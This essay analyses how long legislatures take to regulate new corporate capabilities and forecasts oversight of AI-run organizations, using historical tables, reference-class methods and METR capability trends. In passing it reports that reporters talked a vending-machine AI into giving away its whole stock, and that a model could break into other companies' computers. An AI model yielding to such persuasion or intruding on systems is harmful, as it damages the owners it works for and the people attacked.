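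The AI Act is good evidence for the first of these reasons. Its drafters did not foresee general-purpose models in 2021. They added them later, but seem not to have foreseen that a model could break into other companies' computers before its release. Italy's order is some evidence that regulators can act quickly under an older, general law, although the GDPR is a detailed statute with its own regulators, not the judge-made law Dickinson has in mind.

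His argument is weaker on harms too large or too diffuse for a lawsuit. Courts mostly act after the damage, as with the Revere train crash of 1871, and a company that caused a catastrophe on the scale California defines might not have the money to pay for it. Events in 2026 also suggest that, without a statute, decisions won't necessarily be left to patient judges. Congress held back from legislating, and the executive branch withdrew two products by letter without publishing its reasons.

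### The case for a new agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart start from those events and cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this way of governing "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect personal data.

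An agency would have to publish its rules and defend them in court, which is an advantage over a letter sent late on a Friday afternoon. It would not necessarily be more independent, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could dismiss its heads, and it might do much of what the White House would have done anyway. It also would not have working powers at once. The SEC had a well-designed statute and still needed about five years to secure its position in court.

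AI companies have asked for rules since the beginning. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. When Anthropic protested against the June directive, it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute. By the end of June some in the industry wished for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

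The companies disagree about oversight. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers police themselves. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

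Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed and is supervised by the SEC. Better Markets, a campaign group they cite, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with those laws and that supervision. A FINRA for AI would have no such laws or supervisor unless Congress provided them first. Broadcasters and crypto exchanges also asked Congress for a law, but asking was not enough to get one.

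## Whether response times have shortened

The Interstate Commerce Act came 37 years after American railroads gained the power to dictate rates to shippers with no alternative, and the EU's AI Act came 20 months after ChatGPT. The cases in between make it doubtful that legislatures have become much faster, even though these two laws alone suggest it.

### The cases side by side

The table gives every interval in years, in order of founding date. "At least" marks an interval that was still open in December 2026.

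| Case | Founding year | Capability to founding | Trigger to founding | Founding to effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, US | 1887 | 37 | 0.3 | 23 |
| Trusts, US | 1890 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| Aviation, US | 1926 | 16 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Radio, US | 1927 | 7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Securities, US | 1933 | 22 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Car design, US | 1966 | 58 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Derivatives, US | 2010 | 29 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
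| Crypto exchanges, Japan | 2016 | 6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Platforms, EU | 2022 | 27 | no trigger | 1.8 |
| Crypto exchanges, EU | 2023 | 13 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Generative AI, China | 2023 | 0.7 | no trigger | under 0.1 |
| Platforms, UK | 2023 | 28 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Generative AI, EU | 2024 | 1.7 | no trigger | at least 2.3 |
| Platforms, US | none yet | at least 36 | no trigger | none yet |
| Crypto exchanges, US | none yet | at least 16 | no trigger | none yet |
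| Generative AI, US | none yet | at least 4 | at least 0.7 | none yet |

The time from a new corporate capability to the founding of a regulator shows no clear trend. The median was 19 years for the six cases up to 1966 and 13 years for the seven that have ended since 2010, but the second figure leaves out three American cases that are still open. Including them would raise the recent median to 14.5 years if all three ended today, and to 27.5 years if they outlasted every other recent case. For the United States alone, the recent median is at least 22.5 years.

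Legislatures have, if anything, become slower to act after a trigger. The median delay was about ten months for cases up to 1966 and about three years for cases since 2010. However, three of the four recent figures come from outside the United States, and the British trigger is weak. Congress still moved fast in 2002, when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks of the WorldCom scandal.

Only the interval from founding to effective power has clearly shortened, and it did so about a century ago. It fell from 23 and 14 years in the two oldest cases to less than a year for aviation and radio, and no completed case since has taken more than five years. By the 1920s Congress was writing laws that required firms to get a license before operating, so delay no longer helped them. Judges had also begun to accept agencies' findings of fact.

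### Few cases, and some unfinished

The 16 rows cover only ten capabilities, because platforms, crypto exchanges and generative AI each appear three times. The later rows also include other countries, so a difference between periods may reflect differences between U.S. and EU regulators.

The start dates are also open to dispute. Counting from DeHaven's crash research in 1942 for cars and from the private mail contracts of 1925 for aviation would lower the early median from 19 years to 15. The lag also depends on which harm is considered. The American Historical Association (2024) points out that federal safety rules for railroads came last, after subsidies and economic regulation. The railroad lag would be 43 years if measured to the safety law of 1893.

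The average lag for recent powers is biased downward because it leaves out cases where regulators have yet to respond, which will include the slowest responses. An observer in 1930 would have been misled in the same way. Companies had gained the ability to exploit cars, aviation, radio and the public sale of securities between 1908 and 1920. By 1930 Congress had dealt with aviation and radio, after an average of 11.5 years. Once it had also dealt with securities and car design, the average for all four was almost 26 years.

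### Passing a law

Congress passes far fewer laws than it used to. The 1947–48 Congress, which President Truman mocked as a "do-nothing" Congress, enacted 906 public laws, while the 2023–24 Congress enacted 274. The count exaggerates the decline, since Congress now combines many measures into single long bills. But a proposal that doesn't fit into one of those bills has fewer chances to pass. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 federal bills on AI in the 2023–24 Congress, and none produced a national overseer for AI developers.

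In the EU, the early stage of lawmaking may have sped up. *Accountability in AI* (2021) estimated that the EU went from general discussion of principles to a proposed law about twice as fast for AI as for data protection. It also warned that weak early rules could give people a false sense of security. After the proposal, there is little sign of greater speed:

| EU law | Proposed | In force | Applied | Proposal to application |
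|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-Commerce Directive | November 1998 | July 2000 | January 2002 | 38 months |
| GDPR | January 2012 | May 2016 | May 2018 | 76 months |
| MiCA, exchanges | September 2020 | June 2023 | December 2024 | 51 months |
| Digital Services Act | December 2020 | November 2022 | February 2024 | 38 months |
| AI Act, enforcement on general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2026 | 64 months |
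| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | August 2024 | December 2027 (planned) | 80 months |

The Digital Services Act took exactly as long as the directive it built on, two decades earlier.

### Writing the rules

Agencies work out most of a statute's details after it takes effect, and many legal scholars believe this rulemaking has "ossified," or become so slow and laborious that agencies avoid it. These scholars mainly blame judges, who since about 1970 have demanded much fuller justifications for each rule.

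Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this belief against 2,718 rules that the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990. Up to 1975, the department finished about 80 percent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them and 90 percent within a year. From 1976, it finished only about 40 percent within 200 days and 65 percent within a year, and it needed two years to reach 90 percent.

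Despite this apparently strong evidence of ossification, Yackee and Yackee judged the overall case for it to be weak. The department was producing over 50 percent more rules a year than before, and it still completed about 88 percent of those it proposed. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* likewise argues that a few notorious delays have misled people about government as a whole.

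Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that counting from a rule's proposal leaves out the years spent preparing it. A study of 90 air pollution rules had found that the Environmental Protection Agency spent four years preparing a proposal and only a year and a half turning it into a final rule. If the Interior Department worked in the same proportions, a rule that took two years after its proposal took more than seven in total. Pierce also argued that ossification affects only the hundred or so rules a year with large economic stakes, so any average that includes routine rules hides it.

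Pierce admits having long believed in ossification, and concedes that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of the important rules. But evidence from the Interior Department supports the distinction. GAO's *Bureau of Land Management and Forest Service* examined 168 rules that one of the department's bureaus had started or finished between 1988 and 1997. Only seven counted as significant. The bureau completed four of those, which took between two and almost six years each.

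Other figures for important rules are similar or worse:

- GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) is the source of the four-year average for 16 rules, and it also found that agencies kept little data on how long their rules took.
- Associated Press' *Critics claim feds take too long on safety rules* (2012) reports a GAO finding that the workplace safety agency, OSHA, needed almost eight years on average.
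- Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) put the average for economically significant rules at 2.4 years, rising to 3.8 for those finished in early 2016. OSHA's rule on silica dust took more than 19 years.

The rise in 2016 is weak evidence of a trend, because Public Citizen campaigns for stronger regulation and agencies may clear their oldest projects in a president's last year.

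The formal steps account for only a small part of the time it takes to issue a rule. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which applies the procedure to a possible AI agency, allows up to 90 days for each of the two White House reviews and 30 to 60 days for comments, a total of eight months at most. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) calculated that formal White House review took only 3 to 9 percent of the total time for economically significant rules, though officials can also cause delay before that review begins. Agencies probably spend most of the time on research and drafting, some of it to prepare for lawsuits.

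Agencies can still act quickly by skipping the proposal stage. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that between January 2013 and January 2025 they issued 128 of 1,177 major rules without first publishing a proposal, 55 of them in response to the pandemic. *A Race for the Regs* shows that from 1997 to 2014 agencies also finished rules sooner when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and sooner still when a statute set a deadline. But a deadline doesn't guarantee a prompt rule. According to GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001), the FAA met Congress's requirements for its rules in half of cases or fewer.

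### Lag compared with the spread of a technology

The same lag leaves more people exposed if a technology spreads faster. American households took about 70 years from the telephone patent of 1876 to reach the point where half of them had a telephone. Radio took about 11 years from the first KDKA broadcast in 1920. One way to allow for this is to divide the lag by the time the technology took to reach half of households:

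Relative lag = (founding year − capability year) ÷ (year half of households had it − capability year)

For radio, this is (1927 − 1920) ÷ (1931 − 1920) = 7 ÷ 11, or 64 percent. Congress acted in 1927, when most homes still had no radio.

The internet spread at about the same speed. Half of American households were online by 2001, 11 years after the alleged libel on CompuServe. The United States still has no platform regulator 36 years after the alleged libel, so the relative lag is at least 36 ÷ 11, or about 330 percent. During that wait, internet use rose from under 1 percent of Americans in 1990 to 93 percent in 2023, according to figures Caputo cites.

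Generative AI has spread faster than either. By 2025, surveys suggested that about half of American adults had used it, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. The comparison overstates AI's speed, because trying a free chatbot is much easier than buying a radio. Even so, a regulatory lag of at least four years already exceeds 100 percent of the time generative AI took to reach half of adults. Lags that stay the same in years are therefore getting longer relative to the time technologies take to spread.

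### Three rulings on agency power

Judges' willingness to defer to agencies helped new agencies gain effective power sooner after their founding, but the Supreme Court has recently withdrawn some of that deference. In June 2024, *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. That same week, *Jarkesy* gave people whom the SEC accuses of fraud the right to a jury trial before they pay a civil penalty.

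*Trump v. Slaughter* followed on 29 June 2026. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without good cause. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three and upheld President Trump's dismissal of a commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter. The ruling also affects agencies that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) reports that the Court ruled the same day that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official the chance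 to argue her case.

Supporters say these rulings restore accountability because voters, who cannot remove a commissioner with a seven-year term, can remove the president responsible for what the commissioner does. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that only the power of dismissal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, welcomes the decision on similar grounds and stresses that it applies to any president. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but was less reassured, writing that the agencies' powers had simply passed to the president and that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing."

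Caputo thinks the Court has identified a real problem but chosen the wrong remedy. He describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which government needs experts to deal with complex technology, but judges, legislators and voters struggle to follow what the experts do, so they demand records, reasons and hearings. He says each generation has added such requirements without removing the old ones, leaving government both slow and hard to understand.

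Caputo interprets the three rulings as attempts to move decisions to people whom the public can identify and judge. This would also explain why the same Court sided with agencies in 2025, when it told judges to be less demanding about environmental reviews. But a technical question is no easier for a judge than for an agency, and usually harder. Caputo would rather give agencies and their overseers AI tools that can search and explain huge records, and have judges defer to agencies that audit those tools properly. He admits this may not work. Agencies had reported more than 3,600 uses of AI by the spring of 2026, but he sees signs that many were poorly integrated.

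No American case in the table has reached its effective date since these rulings, so we can only predict their effect on lags. *Loper Bright* matters most where a statute is vague, as the railroad law of 1887 was. It did not end judges' deference to agencies on questions of fact, so an agency with a clear new statute could probably still gain a working power within a year or two. *Jarkesy* will slow some fines but not licensing. *Slaughter* could speed up rules that the president wants, if commissions respond to political unity as *A Race for the Regs* suggests. The next president could reverse those rules just as readily.

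## Turning past lags into a forecast

American companies used new capabilities for a median of 29 years before Congress created an overseer for them, allowing for cases that are still open. Using that figure to predict the oversight of AI-run organizations means treating past cases as a sample. Two psychologists proposed a method for this kind of prediction in the 1970s, and governments have since tried it on road and railway projects.

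### The outside view

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes between what a forecaster knows about a particular case and what they know about similar cases. A publisher, for example, has read the new novel and also knows how novels usually sell. People tend to rely on the details of the case and neglect the record of similar ones, which is one reason they underestimate how long their own plans will take. A builder may think a strike, a storm and a late delivery are each unlikely, without noticing that at least one of them will probably happen.

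The remedy has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class of similar past cases, such as novels of the same type.
2. Find the spread of outcomes in that class. Suppose such novels sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Ask an expert for a guess based on the case itself. Suppose an editor who loves the manuscript expects 12,000.
4. Estimate how well such guesses predict results. If the editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell more 80 percent of the time, the score is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Someone who was right half the time would score zero.
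5. Keep only that fraction of the distance between the guess and the average: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo applied similar ideas to business decisions, arguing that managers treat each problem as unique and ignore the statistics of the past. Lovallo recalls in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'* that the two of them coined the terms "inside view," for planning from the details of a case, and "outside view," for starting from similar cases.

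Kahneman once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. A curriculum expert on the team then recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had given up, and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team took eight more years, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006). Kahneman later wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that such a close match with the other teams' record was surely a fluke, and that even a well-chosen class of similar cases gives only a rough idea of the answer. The teams that gave up are relevant to regulation too, because some legislatures may never act.

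### Corrected budgets in Britain

Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, reduced the method to three steps: choose a class of similar past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in it. He allows planners to depart from the record only if they have evidence that they estimate better or worse than their predecessors. From past rail projects, he calculated that planners should add 40 percent to their cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance.

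The first recorded use of reference class forecasting was in October 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for risk and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. Reviewers instead added the percentages by which similar past projects had gone over budget. They estimated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of covering the cost, and £400 million an 80 percent chance.

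Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun then fell from 38 percent to 5 percent. Overruns fell partly because the budgets were larger and so harder to exceed, and critics worry that builders will spend any reserve they know about. But the aim was to produce realistic budgets, and by that measure the improvement was large.

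*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers on the method. Several studies found it more accurate than conventional forecasting, although one from Iceland found little reason to adopt it because existing forecasts were already good. Some critics attribute overruns to complexity and ordinary error rather than optimism. The British government used the method on HS2, a high-speed railway that still ran into serious trouble. ICE's *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable* attributes the trouble to unclear goals and weak commercial skills rather than the mathematics.

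Flyvbjerg warns that a suitable reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that past cases may not predict an outcome more extreme than any of them. His reference class for roads had 172 completed projects, while the American record of new corporate capabilities has ten cases, three of them unfinished.

### One case, many classes

A publisher could compare a new novel with the author's other books, with books on the same topic or with all hardcover novels. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a narrow comparison class is more like the case at hand but contains few examples, while a broad one contains many examples that may have little in common.

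Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The probability of an event can change with how we classify it, and several ways of classifying it may be reasonable. Many philosophers have considered this a fatal flaw in the theory that a probability is a frequency. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival theories, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief, have their own versions of the problem. A forecaster therefore can't avoid it by calling the forecast a personal judgment.

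The problem is severe for regulatory lags. The EU took 20 months to bring generative AI under a dedicated statute, but 27 years to do the same for internet platforms. A business that AI agents run over the internet has something in common with both.

### A forecast from ten American cases

The American cases are a reasonable reference class to start with because each capability appears only once and the same legislature was responsible for all of them. In the seven finished cases, the time from the capability's appearance to the regulator's founding was 7, 8, 16, 22, 29, 37 and 58 years. The median is 22 years, but it leaves out the unfinished cases, which are platforms (at least 36 years), crypto exchanges (at least 16) and generative AI (at least 4).

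Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each unfinished case among those waiting for as long as anyone has observed it, then drops it from the count. Each time a case ends, the estimate multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction of the remaining cases that did not end:

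| Years since capability | Cases still waiting | Case that ends | Share without an overseer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | Radio | 89% |
| 8 | 8 | Trusts | 78% |
| 16 | 7 | Aviation | 67% |
| 22 | 5 | Securities | 53% |
| 29 | 4 | Derivatives | 40% |
| 37 | 2 | Railroads | 20% |
| 58 | 1 | Car design | 0% |

Generative AI drops out after four years, so nine cases remain at year seven. Crypto exchanges drop out after year 16. At year 22, one of the five remaining cases ends, which cuts the share still waiting by a fifth, from 67 percent to 53 percent. That share first falls below half at 29 years, so the median wait is 29 years.

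On these figures, a new capability has a 22 percent chance of getting a national overseer within 10 years, 33 percent within 20 and 60 percent within 30. The middle half of the lags runs from 16 to 37 years. If AI-run organizations reached a harmful scale in 2027, the median founding date for their overseer would be 2056, and the middle half would run from 2043 to 2064.

That range is too wide for most planning, but a narrower one would be hard to justify. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people give a range they are 98 percent sure of, the true answer typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time. The calculation assumes that the open cases will end at the same rate as other cases that had waited as long. If Congress never creates a general regulator for platforms, the true median lag is probably longer.

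The five-step method can include expert opinion. Suppose a lawyer who has followed the Delaware bill expects a national overseer within four years of the capability date. If specialists could tell which of two past capabilities got an overseer sooner 60 percent of the time, the score would be 0.2, and the corrected forecast would be 29 + 0.2 × (4 − 29) = 24 years. At 80 percent, the forecast would be 14 years. The 29 is the median, used because the average can't be calculated while some cases are open. Nobody seems to have measured how accurately specialists make these comparisons, so the size of the correction is a guess.

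### How far the answer moves

Removing any one of the ten cases leaves the median between 22 and 29 years. Changing the clock matters more:

| What the clock measures, American cases | Median |
|---|---|
| Capability to founding | 29 years |
| Latest defensible capability date to founding | 16 years |
| Capability to effective power | 31 years |
| Trigger to founding | about 10 months |

The 16-year figure is based on lags starting with the crash research of 1942 for cars, the private mail contracts of 1925 for aviation, the mass selling of 1920 for securities, the Orange County losses of 1994 for derivatives, and the ranked feeds of 2009 for platforms. Each of these starting dates is defensible, and using them together nearly halves the forecast.

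The ten-month figure leaves out platforms and crypto exchanges, which have had no triggering event in the United States. It is useful only after such an event, since nothing in the record predicts when one will occur. The chance of a new law in a given year is probably low before a trigger and much higher soon afterwards, so the smooth odds for ten, 20 or 30 years combine these two periods.

The choice of class matters most of all. These medians all run from capability to founding and treat open cases in the same way:

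| Reference class | Cases | Still open | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI in China, the EU and the US | 3 | 1 | 1.7 years |
| Securities, derivatives and crypto exchanges | 5 | 1 | 22 years |
| Every case in every jurisdiction | 16 | 3 | 22 years |
| Internet platforms | 3 | 1 | 28 years |
| American cases | 10 | 3 | 29 years |
| Railroads, aviation and car design | 3 | 0 | 37 years |

The figures for the smallest classes are the least reliable. The generative AI figure depends on only two laws, and the EU began work on one of them before ChatGPT came out.

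### Cases that histories of slow regulation leave out

All ten cases come from histories of powers that companies used before anyone oversaw them. A sample chosen this way will show long lags, because such histories rarely include powers that governments controlled early.

Atomic energy is the clearest omission. The US government built the first nuclear weapons itself, and in 1946 Congress put the whole field under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Companies could not own reactors until a 1954 law let the commission license them, and the first large American nuclear power station opened in 1957. Counted from that opening back to the 1946 law, the lag is minus 11 years.

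Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, is another. Scientists demonstrated the basic method in 1973. The following year, several leading researchers called for a pause in the riskiest experiments, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines. That was three years after the technique was demonstrated and six years before the first drug made with it, human insulin, went on sale. The guidelines bound only laboratories that received federal money. Companies followed them voluntarily, and Congress considered making them law but did not, so under a strict definition the case has no founding date.

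Adding atomic energy at minus 11 years and recombinant DNA at three lowers the American median from 29 years to 22. Lowering it to eight years would take six such cases in all. Researchers who searched hard might find that many, especially among weapons and medicines. But they might also find capabilities that have harmed people for decades without any national law, since historians of regulation have little reason to write about those. Without a complete list of new corporate capabilities, nobody can tell which group of missing cases is larger.

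### An earlier forecast about AI

The closest earlier attempt at such a forecast is *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes by the pseudonymous writer gwern. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong, dates the post to 31 May 2017, four years after gwern wrote the notes.

Gwern estimated lags ranging from more than five years for high-frequency trading to about 30 for computer hacking, and inferred that AI could advance very rapidly for "half a decade or more without any meaningful political control," especially if it made no obvious mistakes. The American cases fit that condition, since Congress mostly acted soon after a trigger and seldom without one.

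The estimates are rough. High-frequency trading became possible around 1998 and grew quickly from 2005, so by June 2013 the wait was already 15 or eight years, depending on the starting date. For self-driving cars, gwern counted from a 2005 race for driverless vehicles to a 2011 Nevada law. But Google had lobbied for that law, which opened the way to testing and licensing the cars. By gwern's own definitions, the law ended a regulatory delay, not a lag. Gwern also considered nuclear weapons but gave no estimate, because they were "born in government control" and it was hard to say what a lag would mean. Leaving them out is understandable, but it removed the fastest case from a very small sample.

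Events since then have partly contradicted the inference. Italy stopped ChatGPT four months after its release, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Both governments used existing laws. Some kind of control can therefore come much sooner than a new statute, though it may be brief. Each of these restrictions ended within weeks.

### Whether governments regulate frightening technologies by default

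The AI researcher Matthew Barnett expects the opposite. In the discussion of *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023), he wrote that governments generally regulate a frightening new technology by default, though not always thoughtfully. One commenter agreed and suggested that AI safety researchers had overlooked this because many belonged to a libertarian circle in the San Francisco Bay Area that expected little from government.

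Atomic energy and recombinant DNA support Barnett's view, since both alarmed experts before companies had anything to sell. Generative AI supports it only partly. Within four years of ChatGPT's release, China, the EU and three American states had passed rules for it, but Congress had not created a national overseer. Frightening technologies could form their own reference class, with much shorter lags than railroads or derivatives. But it is hard to decide who has to be frightened, and when, for a technology to qualify. Cars alarmed many Americans in the early 1920s, yet federal design rules took another four decades.

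AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* cites nuclear power as evidence of how far regulation can go. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000. Their share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s. The essay attributes this to a new regulator, created in 1975, which steadily tightened its rules until new plants were uneconomical. It describes the result as 45 years without new plants, from 1978 to 2023, but concedes this is not quite fair. The period runs from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another, and a reactor begun in 1973 opened in 2016. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates also hurt the industry.

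The essay's other examples include geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and medical trials that infect volunteers on purpose, both of which opposition or rules have held back. But AI Impacts does not go as far as Barnett. It notes that most technologies never face a ban, and attributes the bans that worked to concerted effort rather than to governments' default behavior. Nuclear power also had a federal overseer from the beginning, so its later decline is evidence of how strict an overseer can become, not of how soon regulators respond to a new technology.

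## Whether AI-run organizations belong with the past cases

At the end of 2026, the best-documented businesses run by AI were a café in Stockholm, a shop in San Francisco and a vending machine. Andon Labs, a small company, was involved in all three. None of them could harm outsiders on a large scale, so no regulator is late yet. Past lags can help forecast oversight of AI-run organizations only if these organizations resemble railroads, trusts and the other past cases in relevant ways.

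### What the trials have shown

Andon Labs signed a lease for the Stockholm café and handed the business to Mona, an AI agent built on Google's Gemini model. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Human baristas made the coffee and took Mona's instructions by text message.

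The daily work went worse. In its first month or so the café took in $5,700, while Mona spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that spending went on setting up, so the early loss proves little. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Andon Labs blamed the limit on how much text the model can process at once, because older orders no longer fit within it. PYMNTS covered the same experiment under a much rosier headline, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

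The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, started with $100,000, according to *World's first AI store manager*, a podcast episode from September. In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Its AI agent, Luna, had written an attendance policy but lost track of it and needed a reminder, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna recommended the dismissal after repeated warnings, and that humans reviewed it and carried it out.

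Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a press report from September that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. It also mentions the vending machine, which went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked its AI into giving away the entire stock. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. If that is right, the losses may be a worthwhile advertising expense, and the shop is poor evidence of whether an AI-run business can survive on its own.

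The law has hardly begun to deal with AI systems as managers. The Delaware and Argentine plans for AI-run companies were still proposals, and no AI could own a company in its own right. The EU's AI Act treats software that hires or dismisses workers as high-risk, but its rules for high-risk systems of this kind do not apply until December 2027, about 20 months after Mona began hiring.

### The argument in five premises

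Using past lags to forecast the oversight of AI-run organizations assumes that:

1. An AI-run organization is a new corporate capability, although it is still a firm under company, contract and liability law.
2. People will be able to see the harm it does and tell who caused it.
3. The capability will change slowly enough for a law to fit it when the law arrives.
4. Society can absorb the harm done in the meantime.
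5. The organization will not shape its own oversight more than past firms did.

### A new power in an old legal form

A skeptic could say there is nothing here to regulate. Andon Labs holds the café's lease and answers for its debts, staff and food. If Mona orders goods and does not pay, the supplier can sue Andon Labs, just as it could if a human manager had placed the order.

The earlier capabilities were also mostly specific activities, such as setting freight rates or broadcasting, whereas AI management is a way of running almost any business. An AI-run lender would answer to banking regulators and an AI-run trucking firm to transport regulators. Oversight could therefore arrive one industry at a time, with no single statute to mark when it began.

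The trusts are the best precedent for treating AI-run organization as a single capability. Like an AI-run organization, a trust was a way of organizing a business, and it worked for sugar as well as for oil. Ordinary company law applied to each of its parts, but Ohio could not control the trust as a whole. Congress eventually legislated against the trust form itself.

AI management could open a similar gap once agents make more decisions than their owners can review. The trials have not reached that point. A human checked the most serious decision Luna made, and existing law covers a shop like Luna's well enough. The first premise is therefore not yet true, though it is likely to become true, and the capability date is still in the future.

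### Whether anyone will see the harm

An AI agent leaves a better record than most managers, since its instructions, orders and messages are all in writing. Outsiders know why the café ran short of bread because Andon Labs could trace the cause and chose to disclose it.

Other companies may be less open. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they rested on redacted material. Outsiders therefore know more than regulators knew about Lehman's swaps in the summer of 2008, but they cannot check the reasoning.

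Blame could also be hard to assign. When an AI-run shop cheats a customer, the owner can blame the firm that set up the agent, and that firm can blame the model's developer. Carmakers benefited for decades from similar confusion over whether the driver or the car was at fault.

However, the historical record would still be useful if AI-run organizations caused hidden harm. In two of the past cases, people could not see the harm or blamed someone else for it. The law on derivatives took 29 years, the American median, and the law on car design took 58, the longest wait in the record. Hidden harm should therefore probably move the forecast later.

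### Twelve doublings in 43 months

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

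If that pace continued, the growth during a regulatory lag would be

growth = 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

Congress took 43 months to pass the Securities Act after the crash of 1929. Dividing 43 by 3.6 gives 11.9, or about 12 doublings, which is growth of about 3,900 times. A horizon of 27 hours would become about 106,000 hours, or 53 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. Other lags give very different results:

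| Lag starting in November 2026 | Doublings | Growth | Horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months, median American wait from trigger to law | 2.8 | 7 times | about 5 weeks of work |
| 20 months, ChatGPT to the EU's AI Act | 5.6 | 47 times | about 8 months of work |
| 43 months, 1929 crash to the Securities Act | 11.9 | 3,900 times | about 53 years of work |
| 29 years, median American wait from capability to law | 97 | a 30-digit number | longer than the age of the universe |

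The table illustrates how much could change during a lag. The simplest reason not to treat it as a forecast is that its last row is absurd. The trend has to stop somewhere between the first row and the last, and nobody knows where.

Small errors in the doubling time also change the projected growth a lot. If the doubling time were 10 percent longer, growth over 43 months would be about 1,900 times, and if it were 10 percent shorter, about 9,900 times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

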